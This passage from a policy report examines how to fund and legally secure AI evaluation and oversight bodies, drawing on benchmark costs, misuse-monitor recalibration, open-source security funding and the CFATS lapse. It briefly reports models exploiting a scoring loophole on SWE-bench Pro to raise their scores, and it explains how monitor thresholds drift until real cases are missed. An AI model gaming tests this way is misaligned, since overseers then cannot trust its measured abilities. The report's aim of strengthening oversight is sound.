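The function φ is highest when a question's difficulty matches the models' ability, because a question that every model answers correctly, or that every model fails, can't be used to tell which is better. As ability c rises, old questions stop being useful and must be replaced with ones that match the new c. Few people can write these, so Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost per question rises ever more steeply with difficulty. They add that private test makers spend too little because most of the benefit goes to others, and they call for public funding.

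Esposito and Zhang's evidence on wages comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. More than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% for the most difficult work and close to zero for routine work. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, they found a gap of 28 percentage points between the most and least difficult quarters of tasks.

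The wage data support the claim that difficult work costs more, but not that the cost will rise steeply. A specialist who normally earns $100 an hour would get perhaps $140 for the most difficult tasks, a modest increase. A steep rise would have to come from the hours each question takes, which the data do not cover. The data also come from a single company and include training work as well as test writing.

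Some tests, such as MirrorCode, need fewer expert authors. It can use existing programs of almost any size, so its builders can make it harder by choosing larger ones. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, guessed on Epoch AI's podcast that AI had roughly doubled the speed of building it. He had expected the test to be very difficult, but models solved many of the early tasks before its release.

Esposito and Zhang suggest keeping current questions private while publishing who writes them, how the team checks for contamination, and when it retires a question. A small team can do this cheaply, and it gives outsiders something to check.

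### Recalibrating monitors

A monitoring system goes out of date whenever what it monitors changes. Many misuse monitors give each conversation a risk score and alert a reviewer if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a monitor screens a million conversations a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then get about 1,000 false alarms a day. If a new model's longer answers raise the error rate to 0.3%, they get about 3,000. They must then either skip most of the alerts or raise the threshold and miss more real cases. The software still runs, so no error message appears.

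To recalibrate, the team collects conversations with the new model, has people label them, and sets the threshold again. It should also run the old and new settings side by side for a few weeks. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether a jump in the number of incidents comes from a change in the monitor or a change in the world.

Product changes cause the same trouble even when the model doesn't change. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safety filters that could block a request or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to choose between counting a blocked request as a failure and accepting the older model's answer. Artificial Analysis recorded the switch on about 8% of its tasks, so its score measured a mixture of two models. Graders also change. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models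 that mark its tests, and scores rose slightly.

### What a full run costs

Older tests put fixed questions to a model, and researchers learned to run them cheaply. A small, well-chosen subset of questions ranks models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. Agent tests, in which an AI works through many steps with software tools, are much harder to shrink. The best savings so far are twofold to 3.5-fold, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on a platform for sharing AI models and data. It gives these costs, as of April 2026:

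| Test | What the run covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent, on questions that need web searches and other tools | Up to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | One attempt at each of 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent repeating the work of 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| HAL | 9 models on 9 agent tests, once each | About $40,000 |
| HAL with eight repeats | The same, eight times | About $320,000 |

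Repeated runs matter because agents' results vary from run to run. On one customer-service test, success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. According to Princeton University's public leaderboard, *HAL*, its team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. The leaderboard has five funders, including Coefficient Giving, and receives free credits from OpenAI and Google.

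Longer tasks cost more. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, but a single run on one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI gives each model three attempts at each of 30 tasks, with up to seven days per attempt. If each attempt cost $251, the 90 attempts would cost $22,590 per model.

The cost of an evaluation also depends on which models are tested. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the two models got the same score in September, but one cost $3.26 per task and the other $7.63. An evaluation team has to test what developers release, so it can't simply pick the cheaper model, but it can avoid paying for results that already exist. Hugging Face points out that companies, academics and auditors often pay separately for nearly identical runs,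 and that publishing full records in a shared format would let them reuse one another's work.

### A yearly budget for a small team

The budget below, in US dollars, is for a public team of eight that tests 12 new models a year. A dagger (†) marks each assumption.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 people† at $230,000† each, including benefits and office costs | $1,840,000 |
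| Computing | 16 full runs at $58,146 | $930,000 |
| New questions | 214 drafts, 18 hours† each, at $150† an hour | $578,000 |
| Checking old questions | 150 questions, 2 reviewers†, 1 hour† each, at $150† | $45,000 |
| Security | Separate servers, access controls and a yearly break-in test | $200,000† |
| Reserve | 10%† of everything above | $359,000 |
| Total | | $3,952,000 |

The 16 runs are for the 12 new models† and four older ones† that need re-testing after a change of version. Each run consists of HAL's nine tests, repeated eight times†, and 90 attempts at MirrorCode:

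(8 × $40,000 / 9) + (90 × $251†) = $58,146

The team also keeps 300 private questions† that last two years†, so it must replace 150 a year. It rejects 30%† of drafts, the share of SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI estimated were broken, so it needs 214 drafts a year. A draft takes 12 hours† to write, and three reviewers† each spend two hours† on it.

Computing is the least certain item. If the average MirrorCode attempt cost $2,600, as it did on one of the largest programs, that test would cost $3.7 million instead of $361,000, and the whole budget would nearly double. The staff figure may also be too low to keep engineers whom AI companies want to hire. Even without these increases, the total is about 40% of the most that Congress allowed CAISI for fiscal 2026, and it pays for a team that does no monitoring, red-teaming or policy work.

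### What a 30% cut removes first

A 30% cut means finding $1,186,000. Most managers will try to avoid dismissing people or testing fewer models, because everyone would notice. They can do it like this:

1. Spend nothing on the reserve, which saves $359,000.
2. Stop commissioning new questions, which saves $578,000.
3. Stop checking old questions, which saves $45,000.
4. Run the HAL tests five times per model instead of eight, which saves $213,000.

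This comes to $1,195,000. The team still has eight people, still tests 12 new models, and publishes as many reports as before.

The damage builds up slowly. If the questions are evenly spread in age, a quarter of them are past their two-year life after six months, half after a year, and all after two years. Scores rise as the questions age, so the yearly report shows models improving, as readers expect. Running fewer repeats makes the random error between runs about 26% larger, but only readers who check the margins of error will notice. Outsiders would probably suspect a problem in the second year, once models from different companies all had nearly the same score. A contaminated or faulty question could go unnoticed for longer, since nobody is checking.

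Repairing the damage after two years means replacing all 300 questions at once, for about $1.16 million. The team saved the same amount by not replacing them earlier, so the cut only postponed the expense. If Esposito and Zhang are right about rising costs, the new questions will be more expensive than the ones the team skipped. The team also has two years of poor measurements, and it can't redo them for any model the developer has since withdrawn.

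## What neglected open-source security shows about maintenance

Open-source software, which anyone can read, change and use for free, has a long record of postponed upkeep. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) cites an estimate that over 96% of codebases contain open-source code, but many companies that rely on it pay nothing to the people who maintain it. After serious security failures in 2014 and 2021, companies and governments promised to change this. Their record since then is a good test of whether money raised in a crisis can pay for ongoing upkeep.

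### How close the comparison is

A shared evaluation tool has much the same economics. EleutherAI's harness, for example, is free to use, and every organisation that runs it would rather someone else fixed its bugs. Some of those users are far richer than the people who maintain it. Flaws in a software library and errors in a test's answer key can also both build up unnoticed for years.

Most of the differences between open-source software and evaluation tools make the tools harder to maintain. A serious software flaw eventually causes an emergency that makes the news, but a faulty test produces only a wrong score. Companies that use a software library want it to work, while an AI company loses little if a test of its own model is too easy. A test can also saturate in months, whereas old software can stay useful for years with little attention. Publishing test questions so that outsiders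 can find flaws, as open-source projects do with their code, spoils the questions.

Maintainers of a test of advanced AI have one advantage over those of a popular software library, which millions of people rely on without knowing that it exists. The test may have only a few dozen institutional users, so its maintainers could write to all of them and ask for money.

### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

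OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. The flaw had been in the code for two years.

Eleven developers worked on OpenSSL, largely as volunteers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* The project's foundation employed only one person full time. It had received $2,000 in donations the year before. An essay in ACM Queue estimated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for a codebase of more than half a million lines.

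The OpenSSL foundation earned money from consulting and support as well as donations, but that work took time away from the code. Steve Marquess, who handled its fundraising, wanted at least six full-time developers who would not have to look for commercial work. Just after the Heartbleed disclosure, new donations came to about $9,000, mostly from individuals, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*.

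Larger sums came through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Within weeks it set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII), to which 13 companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total, as Digital Trends reported. By February 2015 commitments had reached about $5.5 million, according to eWeek (2015), or roughly $1.8 million a year for all the neglected software on the internet. For a company like Google or Microsoft, $100,000 a year was probably less than the cost of one security engineer.

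The Linux Foundation (2014) chose three projects for the first round: OpenSSL, the remote-login program OpenSSH, and the Network Time Protocol, which synchronizes computer clocks. For OpenSSL, CII paid two existing maintainers, Steve Henson and Andy Polyakov, to work full time. CII also made possible the team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*.

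This worked fairly well. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, reported that OpenSSL had four full-time people within a year, two of them on three-year CII fellowships. Marquess attributed part of a rise in fixes to the extra staff. Two years later, CII's Nicko van Someren said the team had moved on from dealing with urgent problems and could develop new features. He was describing a project his own organization funded, but the change in staffing is on record.

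The clock software did worse. According to Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*, CII funded both the original project and a hostile rival that had split off from it. Both stayed short of money and people, and CII renewed neither grant for 2017. By then it had a list of more than 170 projects that might be at risk and, van Someren said, more work than it could pay for. It also preferred work with lasting value over "preserving the status quo". Maintaining software that already works mostly means preserving the status quo, so CII gave maintenance second place even though it was created because maintenance had been neglected.

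CII ended quietly in August 2020, when it merged with two other efforts to form the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)* (2021). Peters and Hogwood would call this a succession. One improvement was that OpenSSF planned to rely on companies' annual membership dues, whereas CII had depended on grants.

### Log4Shell and the $150 million plan

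OpenSSF raised $10 million in October 2021. Within weeks, a researcher reported Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool for Java programs. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and the tool was in so many products that companies spent months looking for it.

In May 2022, after meetings with the US government, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF published a two-year plan costing about $150 million. Six companies pledged just over $30 million, a fifth of the total. OpenSSF's general manager, Brian Behlendorf, said in TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023) that the companies didn't hand over the money when they pledged it, because they expected OpenSSF to develop projects and show that they were worth funding first. OpenSSF had missed the $150 million goal, and with the economy slowing, Behlendorf was mainly trying to keep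 the money it had.

Aeva Black, who had led open-source security at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that by 2025 the companies had not delivered what they promised. Cybersecurity Dive, which interviewed Black, notes that the pledges are hard to check because they included services, equipment and staff. Amazon said it was investing more than it had just after Log4Shell, and Microsoft and Google said they were still heavily involved.

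Black dates the change to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the plan. Several companies began moving developers from open-source security to AI, including most of the Microsoft experts Black had worked with. This is close to the pattern Downs described, since a new issue arrived while the old one was becoming expensive. The same shift of attention has since helped AI oversight, which could suffer when attention shifts again.

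Government support faded too. The Biden administration pledged $11 million in August 2024, but Black said in 2025 that the next administration was not following through. Budget cuts and the departure of Black and other specialists ended most of CISA's open-source work, although the agency says it remains committed.

People also kept downloading the vulnerable version after attention faded. Nearly four years after Log4Shell, it still accounted for 13% of the tool's downloads. Maintainers of AI tests should expect something similar, because publishing a corrected version doesn't stop people from using the old one.

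### xz Utils and the exhausted volunteer

xz Utils is a program for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work. The emails quoted in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) show how an attacker took advantage of this.

1. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began to send Collin small, useful changes.
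2. From April 2022, other accounts complained about slow progress and told Collin to hand over the project. They were probably fakes. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to care for xz, and that it was "an unpaid hobby project".
3. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan had permission to change the code directly. In March 2023 they published their first release and arranged for a Google service that tests open-source software to send its bug reports to them.
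4. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers, among files that looked like ordinary test data.
5. About five weeks later Andres Freund, an engineer from outside the project, discovered it. Most Linux versions had not yet passed the new release on to ordinary users.

*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight changes by Jia Tan that contained malicious code. The rest resembled the work of any keen contributor, so a closer look at Jia Tan's record would probably not have exposed them.

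Collin needed a colleague to share the work on xz more than he needed money, and the attacker, Jia Tan, offered to be one. Pay would have given Collin more time and might have made the complaints easier to ignore. But a fund that paid for extra help on xz in 2023 might well have paid Jia Tan.

### Whether paying maintainers works

The Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers surveyed nearly 1,200 open-source contributors in 2020 and found that they spent, on average, under 3% of their contribution time on security. Most ranked money low among their motives. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of corporate customers, about 60% of maintainers were unpaid, and the paid ones were more likely to follow standard security practices. But Tidelift had an interest in that result, and companies may prefer to pay maintainers whose projects are already well maintained.

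The best attempt to measure the effect of public funding comes from Germany. Its government launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 to pay for work on critical open-source software. Contracts start at €50,000 and last 6 to 24 months. The Sovereign Tech Agency, which now runs the fund, invests around €19 million a year, according to NGI's *Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source Software Development*.

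Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the agency, studied 12 funded repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) from four of the fund's earliest projects. The difficulty is to know what would have happened without the money. Domenech Burin took 62 similar repositories that the fund had not supported and used a statistical model to find patterns of activity that they shared over time. The model then estimated how closely each funded repository had followed those patterns before its contract, and projected them forward. The effect of funding is the average gap, δ, between real and projected activity. Since the study measures activity in logarithms, the percentage change is:

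change = (e^δ − 1) × 100

For code changes, δ was 0.89, an increase of about 144%. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if funding had no effect.

| Measure | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes | +138% | 0.038 |
| Accepted changes | +176% | 0.040 |
| New bug reports and requests | +249% | 0.0001 |
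| Closed bug reports and requests | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| New releases | −48% | 0.06 |

Domenech Burin reports the last three results only in logarithms because they are not statistically significant. Funding may still have affected these outcomes. The number of closed reports may well have doubled, but the data are too noisy to tell.

The fund pays people to change code, so the increases in code changes mostly show that they did the work they were paid for. None of the measures covers security. The averages also combine the quarters under contract with later ones, so they don't show whether activity fell back when the money stopped. Projects that the agency nearly funded would be a better comparison group, but they had not agreed to the use of their data.

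The funding seems to have led to more work from existing contributors without attracting new ones. A grant of this kind can clear a backlog, but it probably won't produce a successor for a tired maintainer. The agency has a separate fellowship program for maintainers, which the study doesn't cover. Unrestricted gifts may do even less. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) cites earlier research which found that donations did not consistently lead to more development.

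Other programs report what they produced, with no estimate of what would have happened anyway:

- Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, pays for security staff at important projects and for searches for flaws. It made ten grants worth over $2.8 million in 2023, according to Alpha-Omega's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). By March 2026 it had made more than 70, worth over $20 million. That is around $5 million a year, compared with the $75 million a year in the 2022 plan.
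- GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, has paid $1.38 million to 138 projects, or $10,000 each. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) credits them with 191 new entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and with dealing with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys.
- OpenSSF spent $5.8 million on 14 critical projects, according to OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

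These figures show that maintainers received the money and did something with it, but they can't show whether the software is safer. A rise in reported flaws could mean that the code is worse, people are looking harder, or the tools for finding flaws have improved.

### AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Alpha-Omega's *Grantee Outcomes By Investment 2023* (2024) reports that one search had found 79 security bugs, but maintainers had accepted fixes for only 25. Since then, AI has made finding flaws much easier, but someone who knows the code must still check each report.

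A maintainer who can check ten reports a week can keep up when eight arrive. If AI tools triple that to 24, the backlog grows by 14 a week, or more than 700 a year. Many of the reports are worthless. The Sovereign Tech Fund paid to clear 122 known bugs in curl, a tool for transferring data, but by 2025 curl's lead developer was complaining publicly about the time it took to reject junk reports written by AI.

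The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that seven organisations gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in March 2026, partly to help maintainers with these reports. The donors were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, the money came from five corporate groups, most of which sell the kind of AI that produces the reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the same announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem. Maintainers also need help sorting and checking the reports.

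Some of that help has reached PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (June 2026), a security engineer describes using granted resources to scan software written for PHP. The engineer talked to 35 maintainers and reported hundreds of possible flaws. By the time of the report, maintainers had published nearly 100 fixes.

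The worst problem that year was in PHP itself. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that security researchers found several bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they looked impossible to exploit. PHP's small team of maintainers knew about the problem, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, with some help from AI, turned the bugs into a working attack known as PHP2Shell. They told the PHP Foundation, which released emergency fixes on October 21. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, according to *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026).

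The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. According to Ferreira's headline, the attack was ravaging servers, but Whittaker found that website owners had largely averted mass hacking, and no mass attacks had come to light by October 26. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The lack of damage can't settle this, because there would also be little damage if the response had worked.

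The decision in 2024 was reasonable for a small team. Maintainers with limited time fix the flaws that attackers can use and leave the others for later. But AI has made that kind of backlog more dangerous, because a bug that was too hard to exploit one year may be easy to exploit two years later, even if the code hasn't changed.

Evaluation teams keep similar backlogs. A loophole in scoring code is harmless while models are too weak to find it, so a busy team puts off the repair. Then a stronger model finds the loophole, as some did on SWE-bench Pro, and its score jumps. Teams should therefore review their known faults again, including those they once judged harmless, before testing each new generation of models.

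### llama.cpp and the start-up route

Some maintainers of AI software have tried to fund themselves by starting companies. Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in March 2023 so that people could run language models on ordinary computers. That June, Gerganov founded ggml.ai to support the project, with backing from two technology investors. In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team became employees of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

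In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) argue that the start-up money gave the project time but no permanent home. The investors used a simple agreement that converts into shares later, with no special price for early backers. Such investors have a weak claim when a larger company takes on a team mainly by hiring it, which made the deal comparatively easy. Lee and colleagues do not show the company's accounts. The money may have been running out, or Gerganov may have wanted a more stable employer.

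They also analysed 7,681 accepted changes to the code. Individuals made about 65% of them in the early months and about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. Companies worked mostly on what helped their own products. By 2026, NVIDIA was making about half the changes to a part of the code meant to work with every maker's chips, and some of its additions work only on NVIDIA's. But companies that release models did little to make them run on llama.cpp. Across 69 model families, the median number of changes from the model's own developer was zero.

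The code is still open and free, and it may well be better maintained than before. But its main developers now work for a company that benefits when people get their models from its platform. The same could happen to a widely used evaluation tool. If a company that builds or distributes models hired the maintainers, it could decide which faults they fixed first, even if anyone could still copy the code.

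### Lessons for evaluation tools

OpenSSL's experience supports paying specific people for several years. CII chose two maintainers who already knew the code and paid them for three years, so they didn't have to look for contracts. At the $230,000 a year per maintainer assumed in the budget above, two maintainers for an evaluation tool would cost $2.3 million over five years. Alpha-Omega's average grant, about $286,000, would pay one maintainer for 15 months. The job description should include reading and answering fault reports, since AI will produce more of them.

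Money for maintenance needs to be in place before anything goes wrong. After Log4Shell, a plan took about six months to publish, and companies began to lose interest about six months later. Evaluation tools may not get even that brief attention, because a faulty test may never cause an emergency that anyone notices. The best time to ask for five years of upkeep is probably in the original request for money to build the test, while the donor is still enthusiastic.

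Donors and managers also need to know who depends on a tool, directly or indirectly. The attacker behind the xz backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which doesn't use xz. Some versions of Linux had connected OpenSSH to another component that did, so a list of xz's direct users would have left out OpenSSH. For an evaluation suite, the list should cover the institutes and companies that run it, other tests that borrow its questions or code, and any company policy or regulation that refers to its scores. A list is not enough to bring in money, as CII found with its 170 projects, but fundraisers can use it to decide whom to ask.

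Every tool needs a second maintainer before the first is exhausted. When the backdoor was added to xz, the project nominally had two maintainers, but one of them, Jia Tan, was the person who added it. It would have been safer to choose the second maintainer without pressure from strangers, pay them, and require both maintainers to approve every change, including changes to test data. Fault reports should also go to someone outside the project. Jia Tan had arranged to receive Google's reports almost a year before adding the backdoor.

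## Securing legal authority that does not lapse

A government body, unlike a volunteer open-source project, needs a legal basis for its work and, in most countries, a separate law each year to fund it. The body can lose either one and keep the other.

### Five kinds of legal basis

| Legal basis | Who can end it | What that takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president or any successor | A signature | President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 |
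| Ministerial decision | The minister in charge | An announcement | AISI in the UK, CAISI in the US |
| Statute with an end date | Anyone able to block its renewal | Nothing, since it ends by itself | The US chemical security program, 2007–2023 |
| Permanent statute | The legislature | A repeal, or a budget with no money in it | The US Office of Technology Assessment |
| Treaty | Member states, by leaving or not paying | Formal notice or unpaid dues | The International Atomic Energy Agency |

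People who need to set up an oversight body quickly usually base it on an executive order or a department's own decision. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, two days after Biden signed his 2023 executive order on AI. The institute remained after the order was revoked because it rested on the department's own decision, but for the same reason a later secretary could rename it and change its mission.

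A statute takes longer to get but tends to last longer. Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as other agencies. This probably exaggerates the effect of the law itself, because an agency with enough political support to get a statute would have been more likely to survive anyway.

Treaties are the slowest route, and they still depend on members' money. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never entered into force because several countries have not ratified it. The countries that signed it still pay for a commission in Vienna that runs about 300 monitoring stations. Monitoring would be worse off under a treaty that was in force but whose members had stopped paying.

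### Authority and money can fail separately

In the US, an authorization is a law that creates a program or allows it to act, and it is separate from the appropriation that funds the program. Many authorizing laws also include an authorization of appropriations, which names a sum for each of the next few years. The sum is only a guide, and Congress can provide less. Congress also often keeps funding programs after those years run out. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it provided more than $500 billion to such programs for 2024. A sunset clause on the authority itself is more dangerous, because officials lose the power to act even if they still have money.

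The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lost its funding while its legal authority remained in force. Congress created it by permanent statute in 1972 to get advice on science and technology. By 1995 it had a budget of about $22 million and had published some 750 reports. That year a new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and critics complained that OTA's reports often arrived too late to affect a vote. Congress left the statute in place but provided only enough money to close the office, which shut in September.

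OTA has had no staff and done no work for 31 years, but its permanent statute is still in force, so Congress could reopen it with an appropriation alone. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million for this, but the final budget left the money out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, enlarged its own technology team that year, so members had less reason to revive OTA.

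A stopgap budget, such as the continuing resolution that now funds NIST, causes a milder version of this trouble. It normally forbids new activities as well as holding spending level, which is hardest on a body that has just started or is supposed to grow. Suppose Congress intends to double an institute's budget from $10 million to $20 million, but a stopgap covers the first three months of the year:

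- During the stopgap, the institute can spend $2.5 million, or about $0.83 million a month.
- If the full budget then passes, it has $17.5 million left for nine months, or $1.94 million a month.

If a stopgap funding bill delays the institute's increase, the institute can't hire fast enough to use the money and will probably end the year with some unspent. Appropriators may then conclude that it never needed the increase. If the stopgap lasts all year, the increase never arrives. Under a stopgap, a body that had no appropriation in the previous year gets nothing unless Congress adds an exception.

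### CFATS, a program that lost its authority

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) were US rules meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the places that hold them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began the program in 2007, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, later ran it. As of 2023, CISA classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*. Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and the government checked staff and unescorted visitors against the terrorist watchlist.

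Congress never made CFATS permanent. It renewed the program for four years in 2014, passed short extensions in January 2019 and March 2020, and in July 2020 extended it to July 2023. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it for another two years (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). The Senate usually passes such bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul (R-KY) objected on July 26. The Senate left for recess, and the program's authority expired on July 28.

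CISA published a list of what stopped, which Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) reproduced:

- About 160 inspections a month. More than a third of inspections had turned up security gaps.
- Watchlist checks on about 9,000 names a month.
- CISA's power to require security measures.
- The means to identify new facilities with high-risk chemicals, so CISA and local emergency services no longer know where they all are.

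By December 2026, 40 months later, that comes to about 6,400 missed inspections and 360,000 unchecked names. More than 2,100 of those inspections would have found a gap if the earlier rate had held. Of the roughly 500,000 people vetted while the program ran, 13 were on the watchlist, and at the same rate about nine of the 360,000 would be too. The estimate of nine is a rough guess, and someone on the watchlist isn't necessarily planning an attack. CISA also wanted the program back, so it had a reason to choose striking numbers.

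Paul objected to the cost and the overlap with other rules. He argued in a floor speech that the burden kept new companies out of the industry, and that GAO had found "much of this program to be duplicative". GAO's 2021 study compared CFATS with eight other federal programs and found that six had some requirements that duplicated CFATS requirements for certain facilities. It also found that the law exempted some facilities from CFATS, which left possible gaps. Congress could have dealt with the overlap by letting one inspection count for two programs. By ending CFATS, it also removed the requirements for facilities that no other program covered.

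The watchlist checks cost the government little. GAO found that CISA spent about $500,000 a year on them, roughly a dollar for each person it was checking when the program ended. This excludes what the companies spent.

Since the lapse, each high-risk facility has decided for itself how much security it needs. GAO interviewed three chemical associations, six companies and the industry's coordinating council, and all named the loss of the watchlist checks as their biggest security problem. Companies can't do these checks themselves because only the government has access to the list. GAO recommended a voluntary vetting program, but DHS rejected the recommendation, noting that it no longer had the legal framework that CFATS had relied on.

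Nobody knows how much security has declined at the facilities, and CISA has not assessed the effects. When GAO asked for the old inspection records, it found that CISA no longer maintained them well enough for anyone to rely on them. An oversight body that might lapse should therefore deposit a usable copy of its data elsewhere while it still has the staff to do so.

At the end of September 2024, 14 months after the lapse, CISA still had 214 people working on chemical security. A year later, after cuts across the agency, it had 52. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call. One said its CISA contact had once organised police, firefighters, social services and a railway company when an illegal campfire spread to the facility's fence. Until the end of 2024, Congress could probably have restarted CFATS within months by passing a bill, but now CISA would also have to rebuild its expert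 staff.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies that see signs of a cyberattack can help others by sharing what they know, but their lawyers worry about lawsuits and antitrust rules. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them when they share with each other or with the government. Congress gave the law a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025.

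A government shutdown began the next day, and the protections were gone for about six weeks. The stopgap budget that ended the shutdown revived them until January 30, 2026. Legislators had hoped to put a longer renewal in the yearly defence bill, which almost always passes, but MeriTalk reported that negotiators left it out. The law had lapsed twice by November 2026, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). Another stopgap in September set the current end date of December 11, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CAISI's funding runs out on the same day.

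Paul is the main obstacle here too, this time as chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the law. He has no strong objection to the law itself, but according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's top Democrat has discussed it with him several times without result.

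*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter in which 35 business groups ask for the law to be extended by ten years. The Trump administration's cyber officials also want it renewed. The House version of the new defence bill includes a renewal, but the Senate version does not.

So far the damage looks modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share information about threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share. He works mostly with companies that already share, so he would be less likely to notice those that never began. If a safety institute's future were uncertain, AI developers with agreements might similarly keep sending models for testing while new developers wait to see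 whether it survives.

### The case for sunset clauses

After CFATS, it is tempting to conclude that no oversight body should have an end date. But there are good reasons for one.

Legislatures rarely look at a body that causes no trouble. Under a permanent statute, a captured or hollowed-out institute could go on for decades, spending money and reassuring people that somebody is checking. An end date forces its supporters to explain what it has done. End dates matter more in AI than in most fields because a mandate can go out of date almost as fast as a test. Daniel wants a medium-term renewal of the 2015 cyber law so that Congress has time to update it to cover newer threats, such as attempts to copy an AI model by collecting its answers.

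End dates also change who has to act. Suppose a president has filled an oversight body with friends of the AI industry. If the statute is permanent, Congress has to pass a new law to fix the body, which the president can veto. If the statute has a sunset clause, the president needs Congress to renew it, so Congress can insist on changes in return.

A temporary law is easier to pass than a permanent one. Legislators who are unsure how AI will develop may accept a five-year trial when they would reject a permanent agency. Five years of authority is much better than none, and by the end the oversight body should have a track record and some users willing to defend it.

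The weakness in the bargaining argument is that it treats Congress as a single actor. The power goes to whoever can block the renewal. For CFATS that was one senator out of 100, opposed by 409 members of the House. Renewal also has to succeed again and again. Suppose each renewal has a 90% chance of passing on time. A body with five-year terms needs five renewals to reach the age of 30, and its chance of getting there without a lapse is:

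0.9⁵ = 59%

With ten-year terms it needs only two renewals, and the chance that both pass on time is 0.9², or 81%. The 90% chance for each renewal is an assumption, but even a fairly reliable legislature will eventually miss a deadline if there are enough of them.

### Whether the reviews happen

US states have made the widest use of sunset laws, which close an agency unless the legislature reviews and renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and the agencies that closed were mostly small.

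Texas kept its sunset law and gave the reviews to a permanent commission of legislators and members of the public, with its own staff. The commission normally reviews each agency every 12 years, holds hearings and recommends changes, which go into a bill. Since 1977 Texas has abolished roughly 40 agencies this way and merged several dozen others. The reviews also often lead to reforms in the agencies that survive.

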